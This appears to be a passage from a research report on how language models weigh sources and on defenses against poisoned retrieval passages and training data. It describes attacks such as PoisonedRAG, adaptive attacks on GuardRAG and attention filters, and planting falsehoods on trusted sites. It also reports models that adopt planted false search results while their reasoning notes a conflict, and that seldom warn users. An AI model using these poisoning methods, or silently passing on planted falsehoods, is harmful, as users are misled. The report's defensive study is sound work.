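Telling a model how often a source is right has mixed results. In *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers*, Ravikiran and Vohra (2026) gave four models multiple-choice questions in English and four Indian languages, then repeated each question with a note that a source had chosen a wrong option. The table shows how often a model switched to that option after answering correctly without the note.

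| Model | Source "correct 20% of the time" | "50%" | "90%" | "A subject expert" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.6% | 2.1% | 20.3% | 37.0% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.3% | 8.8% | 58.6% | 66.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 7.4% | 7.0% | 9.6% | 17.0% |
| Qwen3-32B | 27.3% | 28.2% | 25.9% | 37.0% |

Qwen followed a source about equally often whether the source was right 20% or 90% of the time. All four models followed an unnamed "expert" more often than a source with a stated accuracy of 90%. Across all models, the expert's choice changed 41.1% of correct answers, while the choice of "most people" changed 12.5%. Anyone can write "experts say" on a web page, so this weakness is easy to exploit.

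But a high number in the 90% column may be justified. Gemma answered 59% of the questions correctly without a note. If a model is right 60% of the time and an independent source 90%, the chance that the source is right and the model wrong is 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36. The chance of the reverse is 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.06. When they disagree, the source is six times as likely to be right, so it was reasonable for Gemma to switch, and GPT-5.4 may have switched too rarely. Ravikiran and Vohra caution that their results don't show how much trust would be best. They also turned off extended reasoning where they could, which may have made the models easier to sway.

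### Agents and false search results

Yang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, tested 14 models that could run their own web searches. They replaced the correct answer in the search results with a plausible wrong one, for example by naming Olaf Scholz, a former German chancellor, as the current one. The models gave the wrong answer 68.0% of the time. On questions they had answered correctly without searching, they still gave the wrong answer 56.4% of the time.

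Models should often defer to search on facts that change, but false results also replaced more than half of the models' correct answers about facts that never change. For example, all 14 models correctly named Laika as the first animal to orbit the Earth, but several switched to Albert II (a monkey) after a search. Four stronger models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.4, adopted the false answer about half the time on a smaller set of questions.

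Reliability labels made little difference. For six of the models, the researchers labelled the false search results and told the models to take the labels into account. A "Low" reliability label reduced the average rate at which these models adopted the false answer from 75.4% to 70.3%, compared with 74.9% for a "High" label. In Qwen3-30B, the "Low" label reduced the rate from 81.9% to 78.0%. Naming the source was no more useful. Models adopted the false answer 72.2% of the time when the source was labelled as Reuters and 72.0% when it was labelled as Reddit.

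Asking the models to check conflicting results with further searches reduced adoption to 70.0% without lowering accuracy on correct results. Asking them to compare the results with their own knowledge reduced it further, to 67.6%, but accuracy on correct results fell from 94.2% to 90.9%.

Models sometimes repeated an error even when their reasoning mentioned a problem. In a similar test with a faulty calculator, the reasoning of two Qwen models mentioned a conflict in 88% and 96% of the runs where they gave the false result. Across the search and calculator tests, only 4.2% of answers that repeated a false result included a warning to the user.

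### Working out which sources are reliable

If models can't judge sources well, separate software could do it for them. Truth discovery is a family of methods that estimate the accuracy of sources and the truth of their claims together. A source is accurate if its claims are true, and a claim is probably true if accurate sources make it. That sounds circular, but a computer can start with a guess and improve it:

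1. Give every source the same accuracy, such as 80%.
2. Use these accuracies to calculate the probability that each claim is true.
3. Set each source's accuracy to the average probability of its claims.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers settle.

For example, if step 2 gives a site's four claims probabilities of 95%, 95%, 90% and 20%, step 3 sets its accuracy to 75%.

Step 2 applies Bayes' rule in the same way as for Guo and colleagues' predictor. If a question has n equally likely false answers and the sources are independent, a source with accuracy A multiplies the odds of its answer, relative to an answer that no source gives, by

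nA / (1 − A)

For a yes-or-no question, n is 1. Suppose one source with 90% accuracy says yes, and three independent sources with 60% accuracy each say no. The single source contributes a factor of 0.9/0.1 = 9, and the other three contribute 0.6/0.4 = 1.5 each, or 1.5³ = 3.375 together. The probability that the answer is yes is therefore 9 / (9 + 3.375), or about 73%, although a majority vote would choose no.

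This result depends on there being only one possible false answer. When many false answers are possible, three sources are much less likely to make the same mistake by chance, so their agreement is stronger evidence.

| Possible false answers | Single source is right, if the other three are independent | Single source is right, if the other three copied one report |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 86% |
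| 2 | 39% | 82% |
| 10 | 3% | 79% |

When one source contradicts three that agree with each other, and there are ten possible false answers, the single source is almost certainly wrong if the three are independent. If the three copied one report, the single source is probably right.

*Knowledge-Based Trust* (Dong, Gabrilovich and colleagues, 2015) applied truth discovery to the web at Google. The researchers' software extracted 2.8 billion simple facts, such as a person's nationality, from more than two billion pages. Far more errors came from the software than from the pages. In one illustration, a page gives Barack Obama's nationality as American, but one program extracts "Kenya". The researchers therefore added a step that estimates whether the page made the claim, so that a site doesn't lose trust because a program misread it.

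They scored 5.6 million websites for trustworthiness and checked 100 of those with scores above 0.9 by hand. They judged 85 to be trustworthy, but only 20 of these had a high PageRank, Google's measure of a page's importance based on links. Of 15 popular gossip sites, 14 were in the top 15% for PageRank, but all 15 were in the bottom half for trust. A system that ranks sources by popularity would often favour less trustworthy ones.

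Dong and colleagues got better results when they set each site's starting accuracy using Freebase, a database of known facts, instead of starting every site at 80%. The average squared error of the predictions fell from 0.105 to 0.054, although the researchers also used Freebase to grade the predictions. An outside reference like this matters more when someone is trying to cheat, because without one, a network of sites that agree with each other on subjects no other site covers could earn high scores. The researchers said detecting copied claims among billions of pages was still an open problem.

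### Teaching a model about sources during training

A language model might learn during ordinary training which sources to believe. Krasheninnikov et al. (2023), in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, tested this by giving famous people random aliases, such as "xyz" for Cleopatra. They fine-tuned a 2.8-billion-parameter model on questions and answers about the aliases and on statements of who each alias stood for. Each statement began with one of two meaningless tags, one used only for statements that fitted the answers and the other only for statements that didn't.

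The researchers then trained the model on statements about new aliases, without any questions. Afterwards, it answered questions about these people more accurately if the statements had the reliable tag. So the model had learned, without instruction, to absorb more from the source that had been right before. The effect was small, became noticeable at about one billion parameters, and was stronger in larger models.

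In one test, though, the model learned more from a tag it had never seen than from the reliable one, and the researchers couldn't explain why. Real sources are also right some of the time and rarely carry such a clear label. Slocum and colleagues found that how credible a source seemed had almost no effect on implanted beliefs, but their documents didn't show the model which sources had been right.

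Developers can label each page's source by putting its web address in front of the text. In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) added only the site's domain name for the first 90% of training. They left it out for the rest so that the model would also work without it. A model with 1.6 billion parameters trained this way on 160 billion tokens matched the average score of a standard model trained on 240 billion.

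The model's score on TruthfulQA, a test of popular misconceptions, rose from 35.2 to 38.5. But two standard models, one trained on more data and the other on better-filtered data, both scored 37.8, so the improvement may not come from an ability to judge sources. Scrambled addresses also worked, which suggests that the addresses help mainly by showing the model which documents belong together.

Including a web address in the prompt can then steer the trained model. On a test of common sense, it scored 60.9% with the address of Fact Monster, a trivia site, and 53.6% with 4chan's, an anonymous forum known for offensive posts. Invented addresses can work too, so the model responds partly to what a name suggests rather than to the site's record. An attacker could exploit this by choosing a domain name that sounds like a reference work.

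Later experiments reached different conclusions about which labels help. *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025) found that full web addresses sped up training but quality scores and topic labels did not, while *Beyond URLs* (2025) found that quality scores and topic labels also help if they are detailed enough. *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) reports that training with labels can make a model worse at working out from a short prompt what kind of text it is reading. These experiments mostly measured general performance. A more direct test of trust would train a model on conflicting claims from a reliable and an unreliable site, then check which version it learned.

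### Weighting sources in retrieval

A retrieval system can apply reliability scores before the model reads anything. *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon, 2026) multiplied each document's similarity to the question by a fixed score for its type of source, such as 0.95 for peer-reviewed research and 0.30 for AI-generated text. An AI-generated page with a similarity of 0.80 would get 0.24, and a peer-reviewed paper with a similarity of 0.60 would get 0.57 and rank higher.

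In a collection of 120 health documents, this raised the share of relevant documents in the top five from 48% to 72%. The share of deliberately misleading documents fell only from 32% to 28%, and that share rose for two of the ten questions. Misleading documents with false source labels were harder to keep out. With so few documents and questions, the experiment mainly illustrates the method.

A single score for a document is too crude if only one sentence in it is false. *ReliableRAG* (Jiang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) breaks documents into simple statements and has a model rate the credibility of each from 0 to 10. It ranks the statements by a weighted average of credibility and relevance, then links the best ones into a chain of reasoning. The table shows the percentage of questions Llama 3 8B answered correctly in three sets that require combining several facts. ReliableRAG has two versions,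 and these results are for the one that did better with ratings from a model.

| Setting | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultiHopQA | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|---|
| No false document | 49.9% | 23.5% | 18.9% |
| One false document, no defense | 19.3% | 12.5% | 3.3% |
| Leave out documents that a model rates as unreliable | 38.6% | 23.4% | 15.3% |
| ReliableRAG with ratings from a model | 40.3% | 29.9% | 19.5% |
| ReliableRAG with ideal ratings | 53.4% | 45.4% | 29.1% |

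With ideal ratings, ReliableRAG did better than the ordinary system did even when the ordinary system saw no false documents, so part of its advantage comes from organising the evidence rather than filtering it. With a model's ratings, most of that advantage disappeared, and on HotpotQA ReliableRAG beat leaving out suspect documents by less than two points. The main limit is therefore the quality of the ratings. A model can recognise a false statement about Einstein, but it has little basis for rating one about a newly invented disease such as bixonimania.

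Developers can also train a model to ignore repetition. Schuster and colleagues fine-tuned a small Gemma model so that, when a table appeared twice, it gave the answer the original model gave when the table appeared once. Together with a prompt about credibility, this reduced the effect of repetition by 78% to 79%, including for kinds of source that weren't in the training data. Yang and colleagues had less success training models to resist false search results. Their most effective method reduced how often one model adopted false results by only 4.7 percentage points, and accuracy on correct results fell by 1.7 points.

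### Disputes over ratings

Someone has to decide which sources count as reliable. In *TRACE*, Chandra, El Filali and colleagues (2026) blended scores from three rating organisations, giving 40% of the weight to Media Bias/Fact Check, 35% to Ad Fontes Media and 25% to NewsGuard. They say the weights reflect each organisation's coverage and rigour, but other weights would be just as easy to defend. If the first two organisations gave a site 0.9 and NewsGuard gave it 0.3, the blended score would be 0.75, compared with 0.70 under equal weights.

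Different raters broadly agree, according to the earlier work behind Ashkinaze and colleagues' composite. They can still share a bias, though. Truth discovery relies less on anyone's opinion of a site, but it needs a set of accepted facts to start from. It works best on simple facts such as dates, and is much less useful for deciding whether an article leaves out something important.

A single rating also hides differences between subjects. If a site is right about 950 of 1,000 facts about films and 10 of 20 about medicine, its overall accuracy is 94%, but its accuracy on medicine is only 50%. Dong and colleagues found a similar problem with sites that scored well on facts unrelated to their main topic, such as a directory of South American businesses that listed cities and countries correctly. Scoring each subject separately would help, but each score would be based on less evidence. Dong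 and colleagues' software could extract only one fact per page from more than a billion of the pages.

New sources have no track record, so their starting score can decide whether anyone sees them. Dong and colleagues started every source at 0.80, whereas Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon gave unknown sources 0.35. With the lower score, a new clinic's page with a similarity of 0.90 would get 0.315 and rank below a government page with a similarity of only 0.36, which would get 0.324. But a high starting score can be exploited by a spammer who keeps registering new domains.

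Official sources can also be wrong where a minority source is right. Schuster and colleagues think trust in institutions is generally good, but point out that lobbyists can capture institutions and that people on the margins of society are sometimes more credible about their own situation. They conclude that no ranking of sources is right in every context. A system that gives low-rated sources less weight should therefore still show the user when one of them disagrees.

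High ratings also make a trusted site more valuable to attackers. On a yes-or-no question, a site with 95% accuracy multiplies the odds of its claim by 19, even if somebody planted that claim an hour ago. If the site had made 9,500 correct claims out of 10,000, one planted falsehood would lower its accuracy only from 95.00% to 94.99%. Attackers can exploit a site's good reputation through Wikipedia edits, expired domains and comments on other people's pages. The video that impersonated *Le Point* exploited the magazine's reputation without changing anything on its site. Certified defenses avoid this problem by limiting how much a few passages can change an answer, whichever site they come from.

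## Which defenses protect retrieval from planted passages?

A planted passage has no effect until a retrieval system fetches it for somebody's question, and even then the model may ignore it. Choudhary, Palumbo and colleagues (2026), in *Through the Stealth Lens*, describe an attacker as trying to raise two probabilities, and the product of the two is the chance that the attack works:

P(success) = P(retrieved) × P(model gives the attacker's answer, if retrieved)

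If a passage reaches the model 90% of the time and sways it in 80% of those cases, the attack succeeds 72% of the time. A defense that halves either probability cuts that to 36%.

### PoisonedRAG and its headline figure

The best-known attack of this kind is PoisonedRAG, which Zou and colleagues presented at a security conference in 2025. *TRIS* (2026) reports that five planted passages per question were enough for the attack to succeed more than 90% of the time. Five passages are less than 0.0002% of a collection of 2.7 million.

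But the usual test also retrieves only five passages per question, so if the planted ones all rank at the top, the model reads nothing else. Later tests of PoisonedRAG show how much the number of retrieved passages matters. *Who Taught the Lie?* (Zhang, Xin and colleagues, 2025) kept the original numbers, while *GuardRAG* (Jiao, Wei and colleagues, 2026) let the model see ten passages. The table gives results without any defense on Natural Questions, a standard set of search questions.

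| Test | Model | Planted passages | Passages retrieved | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang, Xin and colleagues | GPT-4o-mini | 5 | 5 | 96% |
| Jiao and colleagues | GPT-4o | 5 | 10 | 40% |
| Choudhary and colleagues | GPT-4o | 1 | 10 | 5% |

The attack's success also depends on the model. In Jiao and colleagues' version of the test, the older Llama 2 13B gave the attacker's answer 80% of the time. Models newer than GPT-4o may resist better, but Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.4 still adopted a false answer about half the time when Yang, Song and colleagues substituted it for the correct one in search results.

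Most early attacks assumed that planted passages would outnumber correct ones. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes this assumption as often unrealistic. Attacks that need only one passage have since become much stronger. *ToxicRAG* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports success rates of 61% to 91% with one planted document per question, across four models and three sets of questions. The tests used a sample of each collection, so the planted document may have had less competition than it would on the web.

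Many commercial systems already have a partial defense in the reranker, a second, more thorough model that reorders the search results before the main model reads them. *Reranker Helps, but Not Enough* (Yang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) found that an ordinary reranker, not trained to recognise attacks, cut PoisonedRAG's success rate on Llama 3 8B from 72.6% to 34.8% when combined with a small preprocessing step. Accuracy on clean questions also rose, from 33.4% to 37.4%. The reranker acts on the first probability by keeping planted passages out of the final selection. The same researchers then designed a stronger attack that gets past rerankers with a single document, so the improvement may not last.

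### Answering from each passage separately

Ordinary retrieval-augmented generation puts all the passages into one input, where a single planted passage can affect how the model uses the rest. RobustRAG, from Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption*, keeps them apart:

1. The model answers the question from each passage alone, or says that it doesn't know.
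2. Software extracts the keywords from each answer and counts each keyword once per answer.
3. It discards keywords that appear in too few answers.
4. The model answers the question again from the remaining keywords, without seeing any passage.

Suppose the question is which mountain is the highest, and one of ten passages was planted to name Mount Fuji. With the settings for short questions, a keyword is kept only if it appears in at least two of the ten answers. "Everest" easily meets that threshold, but "Fuji" is dropped because it appears in only one answer, however often the planted passage repeats it. Two planted passages would get "Fuji" onto the list given to the model, but the list would still include "Everest".

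A second version combines the answers one token at a time. For each possible next token, it adds up the probabilities that the model gives when it reads each passage alone. No probability can exceed 1, so one passage can add at most 1 to any token's total.

RobustRAG cut the success rate of the PoisonedRAG attack from 80% to 15% on a Mistral model with 7 billion parameters. The test used news questions from the RealtimeQA dataset, with one planted passage among ten Google results. Without a planted passage, the model's accuracy was 71% with RobustRAG and 69% without it.

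Answering from each page separately works less well when no single page is sufficient. If a question requires combining facts from two pages, the model may answer "I don't know" for both. Reducing a longer answer to keywords also loses much of its detail. Shen, Imana and colleagues (2025) report in *ReliabilityRAG* that when GPT-4o-mini wrote short biographies from clean results, a judge model scored it 81 out of 100 without a defense and 61 with RobustRAG.

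### The voting guarantee

RobustRAG differs from most defenses because Xiang and colleagues can prove a limit on the damage planted passages do. The proof is simplest for multiple-choice questions, where each passage's answer counts as a vote.

Suppose an attacker plants k passages, and each one pushes an honest passage out of the results. In the worst case, every honest passage that disappears had voted for the leading answer, and every planted one votes for the runner-up. Each planted passage then narrows the lead by two votes, so the leading answer is safe if

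votes for the leader − votes for the runner-up > 2k

With ten passages split 7 to 2 and one abstaining, the margin is 5. That is more than 4, so the answer survives two planted passages but not three:

| Planted passages | Leading answer | Runner-up |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 | 2 |
| 1 | 6 | 3 |
| 2 | 5 | 4 |
| 3 | 4 | 5 |

Xiang and colleagues use a more exact rule. Each planted passage pushes out the lowest-ranked honest passage, so a tester who has the clean results knows which honest passages k planted ones would displace. The leading answer is safe if it leads by more than k votes among the honest passages that remain. In the example, if the two dissenting passages and the abstaining one rank last, the answer survives four planted passages, because it still has six votes against their four.

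The simpler rule has an advantage in live use, when the system can't identify the planted passages, because it can be applied to the observed vote. If the vote splits 7–2 and at most two passages are planted, clean results would have produced the same winner by at least 5 to 4. A developer could therefore have the system answer only when the margin is large enough, and otherwise show the user that the sources disagree.

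On multiple-choice questions, the Mistral model was right 81% of the time with clean passages. For 71% of the questions, Xiang and colleagues could prove that it would stay right whatever an attacker wrote in one planted passage. For open questions, the proven figure was only 38%, although the model got 72% right under the actual PoisonedRAG attack. The 38% is a minimum because it counts every question for which the proof fails as a wrong answer. It can be calculated only on a benchmark, where the clean passages and correct answers are known.

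### When the majority is wrong

The voting guarantee protects the leading answer whether or not it is true, so it can block fact-checkers' corrections as well as an attacker's false passages. Suppose seven of the ten results repeat a false claim, two debunk it and one is irrelevant. If fact-checkers publish two corrections, and each replaces a page with the false claim, the false claim still wins the vote 5 to 4.

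This is likely to happen in a data void. In a search for the invented pilot Jepp Hansen, a vote among the passages would have been close to unanimous. Xiang and colleagues accept this limit and say that even a person couldn't answer accurately from such passages alone. With five of ten passages planted, the accuracy they can prove for their defense falls to zero. Choudhary and colleagues make the same point about every defense that relies on combining passages. Once most passages are false, only outside information can help, such as ratings of sources, a database of known facts or the model's own knowledge.

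Knowing where the pages came from can also help. If the seven false pages copied one report, a system that counts each origin once would record one vote for the claim and two against it. However, software often misses rewritten copies.

### Choosing passages that agree

ReliabilityRAG, Shen and colleagues' system, starts like RobustRAG but keeps whole passages instead of keywords. The model answers from each passage separately, and the system drops the passages that yield "I don't know". A small classifier then compares every pair of answers and marks the pairs that contradict each other. The system looks for the largest set of passages whose answers don't contradict each other, and the model writes its final answer from that set.

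If two sets are equally large, the system chooses the one with higher-ranked passages. In an example with five passages, two of them planted, both {1, 2, 3} and {1, 2, 5} are free of contradictions, so it picks {1, 2, 3}. The reasoning is that search engines have fought manipulation for more than two decades, so an attacker should find it harder to reach first place than tenth. This is sensible for popular queries but offers less protection on obscure ones, such as those about Thomas Germain's hot dog contest.

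Keeping whole passages preserves much more of a long answer. On the biographies, GPT-4o-mini scored 80 with clean results, almost the same as without a defense. With a planted passage in last place, it scored 79 with ReliabilityRAG and 10 without. (These plants contained hidden commands, but Shen and colleagues report similar trends for false statements.)

Shen and colleagues prove that if attackers control no more than a fifth of the passages, the chance of a planted one getting into the chosen set shrinks exponentially as the system retrieves more passages. But the proof requires a classifier that, with m honest passages, wrongly reports a contradiction between two honest answers less than once in 2m comparisons. That limit is about 6% for eight honest passages out of ten, and 1.25% for 40 out of 50. The classifier they chose is wrong on about 9% of a standard test. That test also covers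 other kinds of mistake, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but the guarantee may well not apply to the system as built.

### Filtering by attention or by clustering

Choudhary and colleagues argue that if one passage out of ten determines the answer, it must have had an unusual influence on the model. They estimate that influence from attention, the weights that determine how much the model draws on each token of its input as it writes. Their filter adds up the attention on each passage as the model writes its answer, then computes the variance across passages. If the variance is above a threshold, the filter removes the passage with the most attention and checks again, up to a set number of removals.

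When one passage in ten was planted, the filter reduced the average attack success rate to between 5% and 7% on three sets of questions. Accuracy on clean questions fell by an average of 4% to 6%. The filter needs access to a model's internal calculations, so for GPT-4o the researchers measured attention in a separate open model. The filter worked poorly on a small reasoning model from DeepSeek, where one version let through 26% of attacks that used hidden commands.

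The filter can also remove the only page with the correct answer if the other nine are vague, because that page will probably get most of the model's attention. Choudhary and colleagues therefore assume that at least two honest passages support the right answer.

Other defenses look for passages that are suspiciously alike. Jiao and colleagues found that for 862 of 900 attacked questions, software that grouped passages by meaning put all the planted ones in one group. Their system, GuardRAG, retrieves ten passages instead of five, deletes near-duplicates and groups the rest by meaning. It then removes the most suspicious group of at least three passages. A group is rated more suspicious if it is larger, more tightly packed and closer to the question. Jiao and colleagues contrast GuardRAG with defenses such as TrustRAG (2025), which use the model's own knowledge or self-reflection to deal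 with unreliable passages and generally need more computation.

GuardRAG did far better than agreement-based methods when many passages were planted. The table shows Jiao and colleagues' attack success rates, averaged over three sets of questions, with three or five planted passages among ten.

| Defense | GPT-4o: 3 planted | GPT-4o: 5 planted | Llama 2 13B: 3 planted | Llama 2 13B: 5 planted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
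| None | 25% | 31% | 71% | 81% |
| RobustRAG | 27% | 33% | 28% | 70% |
| ReliabilityRAG | 17% | 41% | 15% | 40% |
| GuardRAG | 6% | 3% | 6% | 5% |

With five planted passages, GPT-4o did worse with ReliabilityRAG than with no defense. This is probably because five planted passages that agree can easily form the largest consistent set, since the honest ones may be vague or differ slightly. GPT-4o would then receive only the planted passages, whereas without a defense it would have received the honest ones too.

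GuardRAG has the opposite weakness: it can remove honest pages because they sometimes agree closely too. When Jiao and colleagues added paraphrases of correct passages to clean results, the system removed 36% of the honest passages and accuracy fell from 90% to 72%. The same mistake could occur when several outlets report a true event in similar words.

Voting treats agreement among pages as a sign of truth, while clustering treats very close agreement as a sign of manipulation. Which is right depends on whether the pages are independent, and Bara proved that a system can't determine this from the reports alone.

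### Removing one passage at a time

RAGuard, from Kumar, Nielson and colleagues (2026), in *RAGuard*, has two layers. The first trains the search tool on AI-written false versions of real passages, so that it learns to rank them below the originals. The second tests each retrieved passage by leaving it out. The model answers once from all five passages, then five more times with a different passage missing. Each passage gets a score:

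score = (1 − similarity of the two answers) + 0.5 × fall in uncertainty

If removing a passage makes the model less sure, the fall in uncertainty counts as zero. If removing it changes the answer a lot (a similarity of 0.3) and reduces uncertainty by 0.4, the score is 0.7 + 0.2 = 0.9. The system discards the passage with the highest score.

At a 10% poisoning rate, the attack success rate was 10.1% with no defense and 7.2% with the first layer alone. The second layer reduced it to zero with or without the first. But the attack was weak even with no defense, and each condition had only 33 to 190 questions open to attack. With no successes in 33 attempts, the true rate could be as high as about 9%.

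A more serious problem is that two planted passages can make the same false claim. Removing either one then leaves the answer unchanged, so neither gets a high score. Kumar and colleagues point this out and propose removing passages repeatedly, but they haven't measured how well that works or tested RAGuard against PoisonedRAG.

### Tracing a wrong answer to its passage

When prevention fails, an operator needs to find the passages responsible, or they will keep misleading users. RAGOrigin, the system in *Who Taught the Lie?*, starts from a user's report of a wrong answer, such as "Tim Cook runs OpenAI."

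To narrow the search, it first ranks the collection by similarity to the question. The model then answers from the top five passages, then the next five, and so on, until half of the groups tried do not produce the wrong answer. The search ends after ten passages if only the first group produces it, and after 20 if the first two do. This catches planted passages that ranked just too low to be used this time.

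RAGOrigin then scores each passage on three measures: its similarity to the question, how well it helps a model predict the question's wording, and how probable it makes the wrong answer. It puts the measures on a common scale, averages them, splits the passages into two groups and treats the higher-scoring group as suspect. Zhang, Xin and colleagues report that this identified planted passages more accurately than existing methods across 15 attacks and seven datasets.

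The method depends on someone noticing the error, which is least likely when the claim is obscure. It also always produces a suspect group, even when the model made the mistake by itself, so the operator has to rule out model error first. The researchers assume that users report honestly, but an attacker could report correct answers as wrong to get accurate pages removed.

### Accuracy and cost

The table gives one result for each defense that acts before the user sees an answer. Arrows point from the result without the defense to the result with it.

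| Defense | Test | Accuracy on clean questions | Attack success rate | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RobustRAG, keywords | Mistral 7B, RealtimeQA, 1 of 10 planted | 69% → 71% | 80% → 15% | 2.8 to 3.7 times the response time |
| ReliabilityRAG | GPT-4o-mini, RealtimeQA, 1 of 10 planted | 77% → 76% | Given as accuracy under attack: 49% → 70% | Ten separate answers and up to 45 comparisons |
| Attention filter | Mistral 7B, RealtimeQA, 1 of 10 planted | 72% → 64% | 23% → 9% | Attention scores, recalculated after each removal |
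| GuardRAG | Llama 2 13B, HotpotQA, 5 of 10 planted | 90% with the defense | 77% → 6% | Clustering, with no extra model calls |
| RAGuard | GPT-4o-mini, Natural Questions, 10% poisoning | Not reported | 10% → 0% | Six model calls instead of one |

RobustRAG's ten separate answers don't take ten times as long, because each input is short and the system can process all ten together. The extra seconds matter little for a medical question, but a search engine that answers millions of queries might use the slower methods only for sensitive subjects.

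### Attackers who adapt

Most of these results come from attacks that researchers designed without the defense in mind, but a real attacker may know which defense a system uses. Jiao and colleagues simulated this by choosing planted passages that GuardRAG had trouble grouping together. The attack success rate rose to 23%, compared with 77% without the defense, and accuracy was 64%. A simpler attack, which split the planted passages into two groups with different content, succeeded 6% of the time.

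Choudhary and colleagues attacked their own filter and succeeded up to 35% of the time. Their method needed full access to the model and the honest passages, and up to 10,000 seconds of computing per question. Because of the computing time, they tested only 20 questions per dataset, so each question changes the success rate by five percentage points. The long computing time offers some protection for now, but a faster method could remove it.

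RobustRAG's proven figures hold for anything an attacker could write, including text tailored to the defense, as long as the number of planted passages stays within the limit. An attacker's best response is to plant more passages, which a content farm can do cheaply. Xiang and colleagues therefore recommend also strengthening the search stage, so that fewer planted passages reach the vote.

### Why the benchmarks disagree

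Two studies of the same defense can give very different results. Xiang and colleagues measured an 80% success rate for the PoisonedRAG attack against an undefended Mistral model, using questions from RealtimeQA and one planted passage in ten. Choudhary and colleagues measured 23% in what looks like the same test, but they put the planted passage in a random position, which may explain much of the gap. In Shen and colleagues' tests with hidden commands, Mistral's accuracy was 49% when the planted passage came first and 12% when it came last. Reports of RobustRAG's clean accuracy with Mistral also differ. Xiang and colleagues' paper gives 71%, and the other two papers give 56%.

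Researchers also disagree on what counts as success. Jiao and colleagues count an attack as successful if the false answer appears anywhere in the reply, and count the reply as correct if the true answer appears anywhere in it. In one of their tests, GPT-5 was 99% accurate while the attack succeeded 13% of the time, so at least 12% of replies contained both answers. Some of those replies may have mentioned the false answer only to reject it. Choudhary and colleagues count a reply as correct only if it leaves out the false answer.

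The choice of questions can make attacks look stronger than they are. Zhang, Xin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, compared 13 attacks and seven defenses, and found that attacks that did well on five standard datasets were much less effective on expanded versions of them. Standard questions can also make systems look safer than they are, because many are about long-established facts that a model learned in training. That training may help the model resist a planted passage, but it wouldn't help with a newly invented disease like bixonimania.

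## What can developers do to the training data?

Developers preparing a training corpus have far more text to check than a retrieval system does, so each check has to use little compute. Most such checks measure properties such as where a page comes from or how well it reads, rather than whether it is true.

### Sites, duplicates and writing quality

Developers first choose which sites to admit. A blocklist removes sites already identified, but it misses the same stories on other sites. The developers of TildeOpen LLM used this approach to leave out the Pravda network. Blocking known government and news sites would likewise have left most of the state-media text in the Chinese corpus described earlier.

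An allowlist of trusted sites is stricter and should also reduce machine-written text, which is much rarer on .gov and .edu sites than on the web as a whole. But it would exclude small local sites that may be the only source for a fact, and still admit whatever outsiders post in a trusted site's comments. Developers can also keep each page's address in the training text, although experiments with this kind of label have mostly measured models' general performance, not their trust in different sources.

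Deduplication removes copies, which matters because models learn from repetition. Suppose 30 pages independently report how many people police charged over the Australian bushfires, and 70 pages copy one false post. Deduplication would leave the 30 independent reports and one copy of the false post. But if a chatbot reworded the post for each site, deduplication may not remove any of the 70 pages, because software that compares wording can miss rewrites.

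Quality classifiers are good at removing spam and gibberish, but they score a page on how it reads rather than its accuracy. The comment claiming that gravity does not exist in Australia passed Dolma 3's classifier. A stricter threshold would probably do little to remove fluent falsehoods such as the bixonimania preprints, which at least looked like scientific papers.

### Why an accurate filter removes mostly clean documents

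Suppose 0.1% of documents carry a planted falsehood. A developer builds a filter that catches 95% of them and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. In a million documents, it does this:

| | Planted | Clean |
|---|---|---|
| Before filtering | 1,000 | 999,000 |
| Removed | 950 | 9,990 |
| Kept | 50 | 989,010 |

Only 950 of the 10,940 removed documents, about 9%, are planted. The filter wrongly removes a small share of clean documents, but clean documents outnumber planted ones 999 to 1. If planted documents were a hundred times rarer, the filter would remove more than 1,000 clean documents for each planted one.

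Whether that matters depends on what the developer does with the flagged documents. If people review each one for a minute, they need 182 hours per million documents screened. If software deletes them all, the developer loses 1% of the clean text, which is a small loss if it is spread evenly. The loss is serious if the filter tends to flag unusual medical claims, because it could remove the only pages about a rare but real disease.

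Applying a second filter with the same error rates to only the flagged documents would raise the share of removed documents that were planted to 90%, and still catch 90% of the planted documents. This assumes the two filters make unrelated mistakes, which is probably not true of classifiers trained on similar examples.

The filter cuts the planted share of the corpus twentyfold, from 0.1% to about 0.005%. But a corpus of a billion documents would still contain 50,000 planted ones, and Souly and colleagues needed only 250 to create a backdoor. An attacker who expects 5% of planted documents to pass the filter can submit 5,000 to get 250 through.

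### Machine-written text and false text

Removing machine-written text is a different task from removing falsehoods. Nobody knows the real rates, but suppose machines wrote 24% of a million pages, and 2% of machine-written pages contain a serious error, compared with 1% of human-written pages. Machines would account for 4,800 false pages and people for 7,600. A perfect detector of machine-written text would remove 235,200 accurate pages along with the 4,800 false ones, and the false share of the corpus would fall only from 1.24% to 1%. If people and machines made errors at the same rate, removing machine-written text wouldn't change the false share.

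Real detectors are also imperfect. The better reason to look for machine-written text is the risk of model collapse.

Myakala and colleagues designed SynthSentry (September 2026) to detect contamination by machine-written text before training. It scores a corpus, or a batch of documents called a shard, on three measurements:

- how varied the vocabulary is
- how sharply the frequency of phrases falls from common ones to rare ones
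- how much three small language models disagree about how predictable each document is

Machine-written text tends to have a narrower vocabulary and fewer rare phrases, and the three models tend to disagree less about it. SynthSentry compares the measurements with those of a reference sample from before generative AI was widespread:

score = √((f − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μ))

Here f is the list of three measurements, μ is their average in the reference sample, and Σ describes how much each one varies there and how they vary together. With a single measurement, the score is the number of standard deviations from the average. If vocabulary variety averages 0.70 in old text with a standard deviation of 0.05, a shard at 0.60 scores 2.

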